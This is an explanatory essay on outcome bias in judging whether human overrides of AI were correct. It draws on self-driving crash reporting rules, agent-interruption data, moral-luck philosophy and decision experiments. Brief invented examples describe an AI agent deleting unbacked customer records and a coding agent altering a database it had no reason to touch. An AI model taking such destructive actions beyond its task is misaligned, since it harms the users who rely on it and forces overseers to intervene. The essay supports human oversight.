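# Outcome bias in judging whether human overrides of AI were correct

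## What a human override of an AI system is, and how it is reviewed

A human override of an AI system occurs when a person replaces, reverses or stops what the system recommended or was doing. Examples include a doctor rejecting a computer's suggested diagnosis and a safety driver taking the wheel of a self-driving test car. Lawmakers and companies rely on overrides to guard against machine error. Someone often has to judge afterwards whether an override was right, and that person usually knows the outcome. This knowledge can lead to outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result when the result adds no information about the decision's quality.

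In an invented case, a self-driving test car is travelling along a city street at 30 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. A pedestrian ahead is walking quickly towards the kerb, looking at a phone. The car keeps its speed. The safety driver has perhaps a second to decide, and brakes hard. The pedestrian looks up and stays on the pavement. But the driver of the car behind is glancing at a navigation screen and runs into the back of the test car, and a passenger goes to hospital with a neck injury.

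Suppose the only difference is that the driver behind is watching the road. The gap between the cars is the same, but the second car stops in time and everybody drives on.

In both versions, the safety driver had the same view and the same doubt, and could not know where the other driver was looking. The decision was therefore the same, but reviewers will probably judge it differently. After the collision, a manager will want to know why the safety driver braked so hard for a pedestrian who never stepped off the kerb, and may suspect that the software had noticed the pedestrian all along. After the uneventful stop, the shift notes might call the braking a good catch, or might not mention it. Nobody finds out in either version what the car would have done by itself.

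### Rejecting, taking over, halting

The operator is whoever has the power to override the system, such as a safety driver, clinician, judge, caseworker or supervisor of an AI agent. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let operators leave the system unused, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control.

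In medicine and government, people usually override an AI system by rejecting its recommendation. Suppose a hospital's software flags a patient as likely to have sepsis and recommends antibiotics. The doctor examines the patient, attributes the fever to yesterday's surgery and does not prescribe them. Overrides in courts and welfare agencies work in much the same way. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that many of them depend on this power to reject recommendations. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, told staff to use their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate.

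On the road, the form of override that matters is taking over control. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get round a box truck. The test driver took the wheel and steered right, just as a motorcyclist was passing on that side at about 28 mph. The two collided and the motorcyclist went to hospital, according to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), which the company filed with the state. But only a tiny fraction of disengagements, meaning switches from automated to manual driving, are related to safety, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020).

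Halting is common with AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, a programmer might interrupt a coding agent that starts to alter a database it had no reason to touch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Some interruptions are not complaints. Of 500,000 sampled interruptions that Anthropic had its model Claude classify, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from people who already had enough help to carry on alone.

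These forms leave different evidence for the reviewer, meaning anyone who judges the override afterwards, such as an investigator, manager, juror or automated grader. A rejected recommendation stays on file, so the reviewer knows what the software proposed. A takeover interrupts the system mid-action, so its next action never happens. Halting can also leave a job half finished, which may be worse than letting it run or never starting it. The AI Act therefore asks for a stop that brings the system to rest in a safe state.

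### Leaving the system alone is also a decision

When an operator could have stepped in but did not, a reviewer can examine that choice on the same terms as an override. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that a test driver must monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and must be able to take over immediately whenever safety requires it.

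Decisions to accept an AI system's output are also worth reviewing. The AI Act warns operators about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, and Green gives examples. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man based solely on a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. But overriding systems more often doesn't by itself solve the problem. Green also cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and concludes that people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways.

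Users of AI agents can choose in a setting to let the agent act without approval. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to above 40% among people with 750 sessions of experience. Users who approve each step can reject a bad one before it happens, but those who have turned approvals off have to notice the problem and interrupt. If they miss it, there may be no single moment when anyone decided to let that step proceed, and a reviewer has to ask whether turning approvals off was sensible.

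### How a review runs

Reviews of human overrides in road vehicles in the United States usually begin after a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, sets the reporting rules in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must consider a crash for reporting if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a last-moment takeover does not exempt the crash. The company has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For cars designed to do all the driving themselves, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away, and lesser damage can require a monthly report.

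In the pedestrian case, NHTSA would receive a report of the version with the neck injury within five days. If the collision had only scratched a bumper, causing a few hundred dollars of damage, the order would not require a report, because the test car was the one struck. It would not require one if everybody had stopped, either. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, NHTSA declined to widen it and said that requiring reports of near misses would add to the burden on industry. The agency can still start an investigation from a complaint or a news story, but the overrides it learns about are selected by their results, and it misses most of the overrides that ended well.

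California instead made the override itself the trigger for a report. Its former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered two situations in a car with a test driver: a detected failure of the technology, and a moment when safe operation "requires" the driver to take manual control. Under the second condition, a company had to decide whether the takeover was needed before it knew whether to report it. The DMV later described the same rule more broadly, as covering every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and dropped the requirement because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement covers takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably, but not those made only as a precaution.

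*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV's announcement that the rules had passed, also lists hard braking among the things companies must now report. The version proposed in the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) required a report when a vehicle slowed by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A threshold like this doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt, so it is a rare example of a trigger that could apply to both versions of the pedestrian case, if the road's speed limit was high enough.

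Once a review is open, the reviewer examines the records, as investigators did after a crash in Katy, Texas. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street there at more than 70 mph and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, recovered the car's data. Its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver had engaged the software and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The data therefore supported the driver's claim that the software had been on, but showed that the driver was controlling the speed. Pedal data cannot show why the driver pressed the accelerator, and the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

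Records of AI agents can be richer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists prompts, the model's replies and written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and timestamps. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also want investigators to have documentation of the system and its tools. They note that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as the written reasoning, so an outside reviewer depends on what the developer kept and is willing to share. These records mainly cover the AI system. They include what the operator noticed, feared or remembered from earlier only if the operator wrote it down or someone asks. This is actor information, meaning what the operator knew at the time and the reviewer does not know.

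The party with the best records often has a stake in the answer. Three days after the Katy crash, and weeks before the NTSB published anything, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The NTSB's data later confirmed that part of his account. In the Mountain View collision, Waymo employed the driver, built the software and carried out the review. On the state's form, the company wrote that its driver took control "out of an abundance of caution", and ticked the box for conventional rather than autonomous mode. In a public post the same autumn, *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive wrote that the company's simulation showed the software slowing down, shifting slightly within its lane and avoiding the crash. Waymo had thus presented the same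 swerve first as prudence and then as human weakness. If the right-hand lane had been empty, people would probably have considered the swerve good defensive driving.

A reviewer's conclusion can serve several purposes at once. The Katy driver faces a manslaughter charge, according to Notebookcheck, and Transport Topics reports a lawsuit against Tesla over the death. The NTSB aims to issue safety recommendations, while NHTSA uses crash reports to look for defects that might require a recall. A company may also use the conclusion to change its software. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo simulates what would have happened without each disengagement, uses the result to develop fixes, and adds the event to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. These users do not all mean the same thing by a correct override. A prosecutor cares about what the driver knew and intended, while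 an engineer may care only about what the car would have done without the override.

### What the result leaves out

An operator can accept or override the AI's output, and the result can be good or bad, so there are four kinds of case. In each, the reviewer sees what happened after the operator's choice and has to guess what would have happened after the other choice.

| | Good result | Bad result |
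|---|---|---|
| **Override** | Can see: the operator stepped in and no harm followed. Cannot see: whether any harm was on its way. | Can see: the operator stepped in and harm followed. Cannot see: whether the AI, left alone, would have done better or worse. |
| **No override** | Can see: the AI carried on and no harm followed. Cannot see: whether the operator judged the risk well or was not paying attention. | Can see: the AI carried on and harm followed. Cannot see: whether stepping in would have prevented the harm, or caused a different one. |

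Reviewers cannot observe what would have happened had the operator acted differently. After an override, they don't know what the AI would have done if left alone. Schwall and colleagues note that in their own test fleet, the result of an event with an operator on board may differ from what the same car would have produced alone. When nobody stepped in, the AI's conduct is fully recorded, but reviewers don't know what a human would have done, including whether a person could have reacted in time.

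The two cells on the left attract little scrutiny because the cases in them don't lead to crash reports, but they can still include bad decisions. A safety driver who brakes for shadows all day, or one who isn't paying attention, may be lucky enough to go months without a collision. Investigators mostly see cases from the cells on the right, where knowing the result can also distort their judgment through hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that a known result was more foreseeable than it was. To someone reading the file on the first version of the pedestrian case, it can seem obvious that braking hard in traffic would cause a rear-end collision. The safety driver had a second to decide, with a pedestrian at the kerb, and didn't know what the outcome would be.

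## Four meanings of a correct override

Two reviewers can agree on every fact about an override and still disagree about whether it was correct. One may mean that it prevented an accident, and the other that the operator made a sensible choice. "Correct" could have at least four meanings here, and each needs its own name.

An override is *necessary* if the harm would have happened without it. It is *beneficial* if things went better overall, counting its drawbacks, than they would have gone without it. It is *justified* if its expected benefits exceeded its expected drawbacks, given what the operator knew or should have known at the time. (Expected benefits are the sum of the possible benefits, each multiplied by its probability, and expected drawbacks are calculated the same way.) It is *authorised* if the operator's role and rules allowed or required it.

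Some overrides are correct in all four senses, such as when the software fails to detect a child in the road and the safety driver brakes. In the following invented cases, the override is correct in some senses but not others.

An AI agent starts to delete a folder of customer records that has no backup. Its supervisor, whose job includes stopping the agent, sees this and cuts the power to the server, which saves the records. The company's inventory lists only the customer records on that server, but the payroll database is there too, and the sudden shutdown corrupts it. Rebuilding the database costs far more than losing the records would have.

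A hospital's software recommends an antibiotic. The doctor is annoyed with the software company's sales representative and, out of spite, prescribes an older drug that usually works less well. The infection clears up anyway. A later test shows that the patient has a severe allergy to the recommended antibiotic, which nobody had known about.

Suppose that, in the version of the pedestrian case where everybody stops safely, the pedestrian would have stayed on the pavement even if the test car had kept its speed.

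At a chemical plant where an AI system runs the cooling, only the shift manager may shut the system down. A trainee sees the pressure in a tank climbing towards its limit, cannot reach the manager and presses the stop button. Investigators later establish that the tank would have burst within minutes and killed several people.

| Override | Necessary | Beneficial | Justified | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
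| Supervisor cuts the power | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor rejects the antibiotic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety driver brakes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trainee stops the cooling system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

To decide whether an override was necessary or beneficial, a reviewer has to know what would have happened if the operator had acted differently (the counterfactual). An override can be beneficial without being necessary, for example if a programmer interrupts an agent doing a harmless job slowly and suggests a quicker method. A necessary override also doesn't have to be the mildest act that would have worked. The supervisor, for example, could perhaps have saved the records by ending one process.

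Whether an override was justified depends on the information the operator had or should have had, not on why they overrode the AI. If the allergy had been written at the top of the patient's chart and the doctor had not looked, the override would still count as justified because the doctor should have known, even though the reasoning was poor. A reviewer who wants to assess the doctor as well as the override should record both that the override was justified and that the doctor did not check the chart.

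Authorisation is usually the easiest to check, because the reviewer can look it up. But it is little guide to whether an override was correct in the other three senses. The judges in Green's survey who overrode recommendations to release defendants were authorised to do so. The trainee's case is a reason to reconsider the plant's rule, although the owners might sensibly keep it if trainees who are sure they should stop the system are usually wrong.

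Reviews often mix these meanings up. California's former reporting rule covered moments when safe operation "requires" the driver to take control. A company that read this as necessary overrides could leave out any takeover its simulations showed was unnecessary, while one that read it as justified overrides would have to include many of those takeovers. In the Mountain View collision, Waymo's simulation showed the software avoiding the crash. If that was right, the test driver's swerve was neither necessary nor beneficial. It could still have been justified, depending on what the driver could see of the car on the left and should have known about the motorcyclist on the right.

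### When an override is justified

Suppose an override always causes a harm of size *c* and prevents a loss of size *L* with probability *p*. The harm might be a delay or a jolt to the passengers, and the loss might be a death or a destroyed database, both measured on the same scale. Here *p* is the probability that the loss would otherwise happen and the override would prevent it. If there is a 0.2% chance of a collision, and braking would prevent half of such collisions, then *p* is 0.1%.

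On average, overriding saves *p* × *L* and costs *c*. It is therefore justified when *pL* > *c*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule:

*p* > *c*/*L*

For example, let *c* = 1, *L* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.001. The threshold is 1/10,000, or 0.0001, and *p* is ten times higher, so the operator should override. In 1,000 such cases, the operator spends 1,000 and averts, on average, one loss of 10,000. The other 999 overrides avert nothing, but they are still justified because the operator could not tell in advance which case would lead to the loss.

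If each of the 1,000 overrides independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting a loss, the chance that none of them does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a manager reviewing the whole series would find 1,000 interruptions and no prevented accident.

Operators who override too readily also do badly under the same rule. If a safety driver brakes for shadows, and each stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the loss, the driver spends 100,000 for every 10,000 saved.

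A safety driver isn't expected to do this arithmetic in a second, but a reviewer can do it afterwards without an exact figure for *p*. In the example, a reviewer unsure whether the chance was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 could still conclude that the override was justified, because both are above the threshold. The estimate should reflect the evidence the operator had or should have had, rather than how frightened the operator felt.

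Doctors and patients can use thresholds too. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate decisions, including one in which a woman had a 5% chance of cancer and agreed with her doctor to treat it immediately only if the probability reached 20%. That threshold fits the rule if immediate treatment is a fifth as bad as the harm it would prevent.

Overrides can also do harm themselves. Let *q* be the probability that the override causes a harm of size *H* that would not otherwise have happened. The expected cost is now *c* + *qH*, and the override is justified when:

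*p* > (*c* + *qH*)/*L*

In the pedestrian case, suppose that hitting the pedestrian counts as 10,000 units of harm, the jolt of hard braking as 1, and a rear-end collision with a neck injury as 2,000. Braking has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the pedestrian and a 1 in 500 chance of causing the rear-end collision. It causes an expected harm of 1 + 4 = 5 and prevents an expected harm of 10, so the safety driver should brake. On average, 1,000 such stops would cause two collisions and save one pedestrian. A reviewer who counted these incidents without weighing their severity would conclude that safety drivers should not brake.

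The verdict can change with what the safety driver knows about the road behind. If a van is following so closely that the chance of a collision is 1 in 200, the expected cost is 11, and hard braking is no longer justified, although gentle braking might be. In the pedestrian case, the safety driver couldn't know that the driver behind was looking at a screen, so *q* should be how often drivers at that distance fail to stop in time.

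### Why the result does not change the quality of the decision

These calculations leave out how things turned out. Baron and Hershey defend leaving it out, and their argument has four premises:

1. The quality of a decision depends on how well the operator chose among the available options, given the stakes and the probabilities on the information at the time.
2. The result was not part of that information, because it came later.
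3. The result can therefore affect the rating only indirectly, as a clue to something that the reviewer does not know about the operator's information.
4. The reviewer already knows everything relevant that the operator knew.

If all four are true, the reviewer has no reason to raise or lower the rating because of the result. The safety driver who braked before the collision and the one who braked before the uneventful stop should get the same rating.

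Baron and Hershey distinguish actor information, which only the operator has, from joint information, which the operator and reviewer share, and judge information, such as the result, which only the reviewer has. The fourth premise is in effect that there is no actor information. In most real reviews there is some, so a bad result can be fair evidence about what the operator knew.

Results can also be useful for future decisions. In Baron and Hershey's example, people drawing cards from a deck learn something from each draw if they don't know how many cards are red, but learn nothing if they know it is an ordinary deck and each card goes back in. Similarly, a series of rear-end collisions might show that drivers fail to stop in time more often than anybody had thought. Safety drivers should then use a higher *q*, but a reviewer shouldn't apply it to someone who braked before it was available.

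### Whether the operator should have found out more

After the rear-end collision, a manager might object that the safety driver should have checked the mirror before braking. The definition of a justified override covers this objection because it includes what the operator should have known as well as what they knew.

But the objection doesn't justify judging by results. As Baron and Hershey point out, it applies equally whether the outcome is good or bad, and a bad outcome just makes it more noticeable. If the safety driver had gone a minute without looking in the mirror, that was a lapse in both versions of the pedestrian case, and the manager should raise it after the uneventful stop too.

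Gathering more information is also a decision, and it has downsides. A safety driver who has one second to act and spends half of it looking in the mirror has much less room to brake. A check is worth making only if the result could change what the operator does.

In the cancer scenario, for example, the doctor could order an X-ray that detected 80% of cancers and gave a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Out of 1,000 women like this one, 50 would have cancer, and the X-ray would flag 40 of them along with 190 of the 950 healthy women. A woman with a positive result would therefore have a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, or about 17%, which is still below the agreed threshold of 20%. The X-ray could not have affected the treatment, and it carried a cost and some danger.

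The students approved of ordering the X-ray anyway. On a scale from −30 to 30, their average ratings were positive when the doctor ordered it and negative when the doctor did not, whether or not the woman turned out to have cancer. Reviewers may be just as inclined to favour checking for its own sake. A reviewer who thinks an operator should have checked something ought to explain what the operator could then have done differently.

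### Whether consequences are what matter

A consequentialist, who thinks the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, might reject the first premise. The safety driver's good reasoning doesn't lessen the passenger's neck injury.

The injury is bad, but that does not make the decision bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) separates judgments about states of affairs from judgments about whether an action was right, what a person's character is like and who is to blame. A reviewer can think that the override turned out terribly, and so was not beneficial, but that the safety driver chose well.

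A strict consequentialist could insist that only the beneficial sense counts. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, note that criminal law and ethics define negligence by how probable the harm was when the person acted, and that hard-nosed consequentialists are the exception. Awkwardly, if the pedestrian would have stayed on the pavement anyway, the strict consequentialist must also call the uneventful stop wrong, because it jolted the passengers for nothing. They must also call the 999 overrides in the worked example wrong.

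It also can't guide operators, because they have to choose before the consequences occur. Even someone who cared only about consequences would do best in the long run by following expected costs and benefits. Consequences already determine *c*, *L* and *H*, and the argument only rules out counting a consequence again after it has happened.

### Moral luck

Another objection is that people hold each other responsible for results, and may be right to. Philosophers call it moral luck when someone can rightly be judged morally for something even though a significant part of it was beyond their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out the problem in two articles in the 1970s. It begins with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control.

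Most people find this principle plausible but don't seem to follow it. Suppose two drivers forget to get their brakes checked and both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in front of the car. Many people would blame that driver more. American law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the intended victim survived only by tripping as the bullet arrived. If these practices are right, perhaps a reviewer can judge the safety driver more harshly after the collision.

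However, both drivers with bad brakes were already at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two drivers who take every precaution, one of whom hits a dog that runs into the road. In that case, people seem reluctant to blame either driver more than the other. An operator who makes a justified override is more like the careful drivers. Moral luck therefore applies most strongly to operators who made a poor decision, such as braking for a shadow, and were then unlucky.

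Some philosophers distinguish between being responsible for more and being more responsible. Suppose two people brake equally carelessly, but one injures a passenger and the other is on an empty road. Only the first has an injury to answer for, but they may be equally blameworthy. A company can therefore apologise to the injured passenger and pay compensation without rating the two decisions differently.

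Kneer and Machery tested whether people judge by luck. In their scenario, a mother leaves her two-year-old son standing next to a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version she returns and he is where she left him, and in the other he has drowned. When 196 participants each read only one version, those who read about the drowning judged the mother more harshly. In experiments where the same people judged both versions, the vast majority rated the two mothers as equally blameworthy and their actions as equally wrong. The outcome affected participants' views on punishment more than their views on blame.

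Kneer and Machery conclude that people who see only one version judge the mother differently because they disagree about how probable the harm was, and so about how negligent she was. On this evidence, much of the apparent support for moral luck disappears once people can compare the cases. A defender of moral luck could reply that the puzzle concerns reactions people cannot shake off, not the answers they give when they compare two cases. Even if so, those reactions are a weak basis for rating an override, since most reviewers would give both overrides the same rating if they saw them together, and in practice they usually see only one.

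Punishment is partly separate from judging the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse, because what someone knew is often hard to find out and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Even when it is clear what they knew, a general rule may set a clearer precedent for others. An organisation could follow such a rule for penalties and still judge the decision on the information available at the time.

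Nagel also pointed out that luck affects the situations people face and the characters they have, so a strict Control Principle might leave nothing to judge anyone for. A reviewer of an override can still judge whether the operator chose well on the available information without deciding how much praise or blame the operator ultimately deserves.

### How researchers measure reliance on AI

Researchers who study AI advice usually call a person's reliance on it appropriate if the person accepts the advice when it is correct and overrides it when it is wrong. In a typical experiment, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer, which the researchers compare with the correct one.

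Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. The studies fall into three schools, but all of them treat rejecting the AI's advice as correct only if the advice was wrong. These are the most common measures:

| Measure | Studies using it | How it treats an override |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | Any correct final answer counts, whether or not the person overrode the AI |
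| Over-reliance | 13 | The error is accepting wrong advice, so overriding wrong advice is correct |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Overriding correct advice is an error |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | If the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, sticking to the first answer is an error |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | If the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, sticking to the first answer is correct |
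| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | An override is correct if the final answer is correct |
| Agreement and switching rates | 8 each | Not graded as right or wrong |

The measures of relative reliance use only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when they already agree. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), other studies check whether people and AI together do better than people alone, and do not grade individual choices. Text from a language model often has no single correct answer to compare it with, so Raees and Papangelis suggest it may need different measures.

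The newest experiments still grade overrides by whether the AI was correct. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers call an override corrective if the advice was wrong and detrimental if it was correct. A participant who knew nothing about cars would have done best to follow the advice every time, but would still have been marked wrong in a quarter of the cases.

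Over many trials this is not a serious problem, because luck averages out. People who reject wrong advice more often than correct advice have some ability to tell the two apart. But the same standard becomes a problem when someone uses it to grade a single override.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this standard outcome-graded reliance and gives several examples against it. Choosing the best doctor in the world is not inappropriate just because the treatment fails. Two identical loan applications might get the same advice from the AI, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under this standard, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told them apart.

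The standard also doesn't measure whether the person's replacement answer is right. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is wrong. Working alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, so with the AI's help they reach 82% and 55%. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, because rejecting a wrong answer counts as appropriate even if the replacement is wrong too.

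Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate if the person accepts the AI's advice when they should expect it to outperform them, and rejects the advice otherwise. The expectation could come from the AI's past record or from details of the case. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. The expectation could also come from the advice itself, if the AI rarely gives false positives but often misses things.

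This is close to asking whether an override was justified, but it leaves out the stakes. Fok and Weld write that the best strategy is to rely on whoever is most likely to be correct. In the worked example, if the override could always stop the harm, software that predicted no harm would be right at least 999 times in 1,000, and an operator who always expected harm would almost always be wrong. Overriding would still be the better choice, because a loss that isn't prevented costs 10,000 times as much as a needless override.

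Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, bring the stakes in by scoring decisions by their payoff. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree. They then compare four scores:

- The baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own first judgment, whichever is better.
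- The benchmark, *R*, is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff.
- The constrained benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the score of a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real person did, but chooses the best cases in which to do so.
- The actual score, *B*, is what the person achieved.

The gap between *R* and *R*ₘ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the gap between *R*ₘ and *B* is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by *R* − *R*₀, the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources of advice. Suppose the baseline *R*₀ is 70 points, the benchmark *R* is 80, the constrained benchmark *R*ₘ is 78 and the actual score *B* is 72. The person has lost 20% of the possible gain by overriding at the wrong rate and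 60% by overriding in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had thought, but this hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person could have gained little by overriding it.

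This method has limits as a way of judging overrides. When every case is unique, a benchmark calculated directly from the experiment's data can in effect use the correct answer to each case, which makes the assessment depend on results again. Guo and colleagues treat that version as an upper bound and reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases. The method also describes a pattern over many decisions, so it cannot show whether one override was justified. And it requires both the person's first judgment and the correct answer. After a takeover on the road, a reviewer often has neither, because the safety driver had no time to record a judgment and the car never finished what it was doing.

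## Outcome bias: judging the decision by its result

Baron and Hershey argued that a decision's result should not change how a reviewer rates it if the reviewer knows everything relevant that the operator knew. In all five of their experiments, however, people thought better of a decision, or of the person who made it, when it turned out well.

The participants judged decisions about medical treatments and gambles, not overrides of AI. But reviewing an override is a similar task, because the reviewer knows a result that the decision-maker did not.

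### The surgery experiment

In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a list of 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. The same case appeared elsewhere in the list, except that the man died.

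The students rated each decision on a seven-point scale, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions included a reminder to evaluate the quality of the thinking behind each decision.

The stated 8% risk makes this a test of outcome bias. Without it, a student could reasonably have inferred from the death that the operation was unusually risky for this man and that the physician knew it. A student might also have seen the death as more predictable than it was, which would be hindsight bias. Because the risk was 8% in both versions, neither explanation should apply to students who believed the figure.

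The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their results, the average gap was 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest.

Some students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. In other versions the patient made the decision, and a patient is less likely to have hidden medical knowledge. In the surgery cases, the gap was smaller but still present when the patient decided (0.48 points, compared with 0.80 for physicians).

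Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. One was unsure and seven said no, though all seven had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but each had rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points on average. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but their answers suggest that reviewers cannot always tell when a result has influenced them.

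### What happens when people see only one version

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each participant read just one version, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including one about the 8% risk.

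When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings, and a *d* of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The *d* was 1.10 for physicians' decisions and 0.77 for patients' decisions. For the same cases in the original experiment, it was 0.53 and 0.21.

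The change of design probably explains part of the increase. The original study used a within-participants design, so every student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues used a between-participants design, so each person saw only one version and had no earlier rating to stay consistent with. Kneer and Machery's bath scenario showed a similar contrast, as most people judged the two mothers alike once they saw both.

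However, the values of *d* are not directly comparable across the two designs, and Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario that may happen to produce a strong effect. The between-participants figure is still more relevant to overrides, because reviewers usually see only one version of events.

The replication also casts doubt on the idea that most people reject judging decisions by their results. Only 44 of 705 participants said they definitely or probably should not take the outcome into account. Participants answered this question after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending those ratings. Even the 44 rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96), though the size of that gap is uncertain with so few people.

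*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a harder test: a version of the bypass case that changed the risk along with the result. The operation that succeeded had an 8% death rate, while the one that killed the patient had a death rate of only 2%. Given the information available beforehand, the second decision was clearly better. The result nevertheless led participants to rate it lower, at an average of 0.88 against 1.66 for the riskier operation that succeeded. A later wave of the survey found much the same (1.04 against 1.64).

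### What the other choice would have brought

A reviewer may also learn the foregone outcome, meaning the result the option not taken would have produced. Baron and Hershey tested whether knowing this also affects ratings in their third experiment. They used gambles because in medicine people usually don't find out what the other treatment would have done.

In one set of cases, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel settles the gamble, and he will learn how it came out whether or not he takes it. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30:

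| Choice | What he won | What the other option would have paid | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $300 | $200 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | Nothing | $200 | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | $200 | $300 | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | $200 | Nothing | 15.1 |

In both of the last two rows, the man declines the gamble and receives the same amount of money. The rows differ only in where the wheel landed afterward, yet the students thought his decision was better when the gamble would have lost.

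Across all 16 gambles, winning instead of losing raised the rating by 9.91 points on average. The rating rose about half as much, by 5.03 points, when the option not chosen would have turned out badly instead of well.

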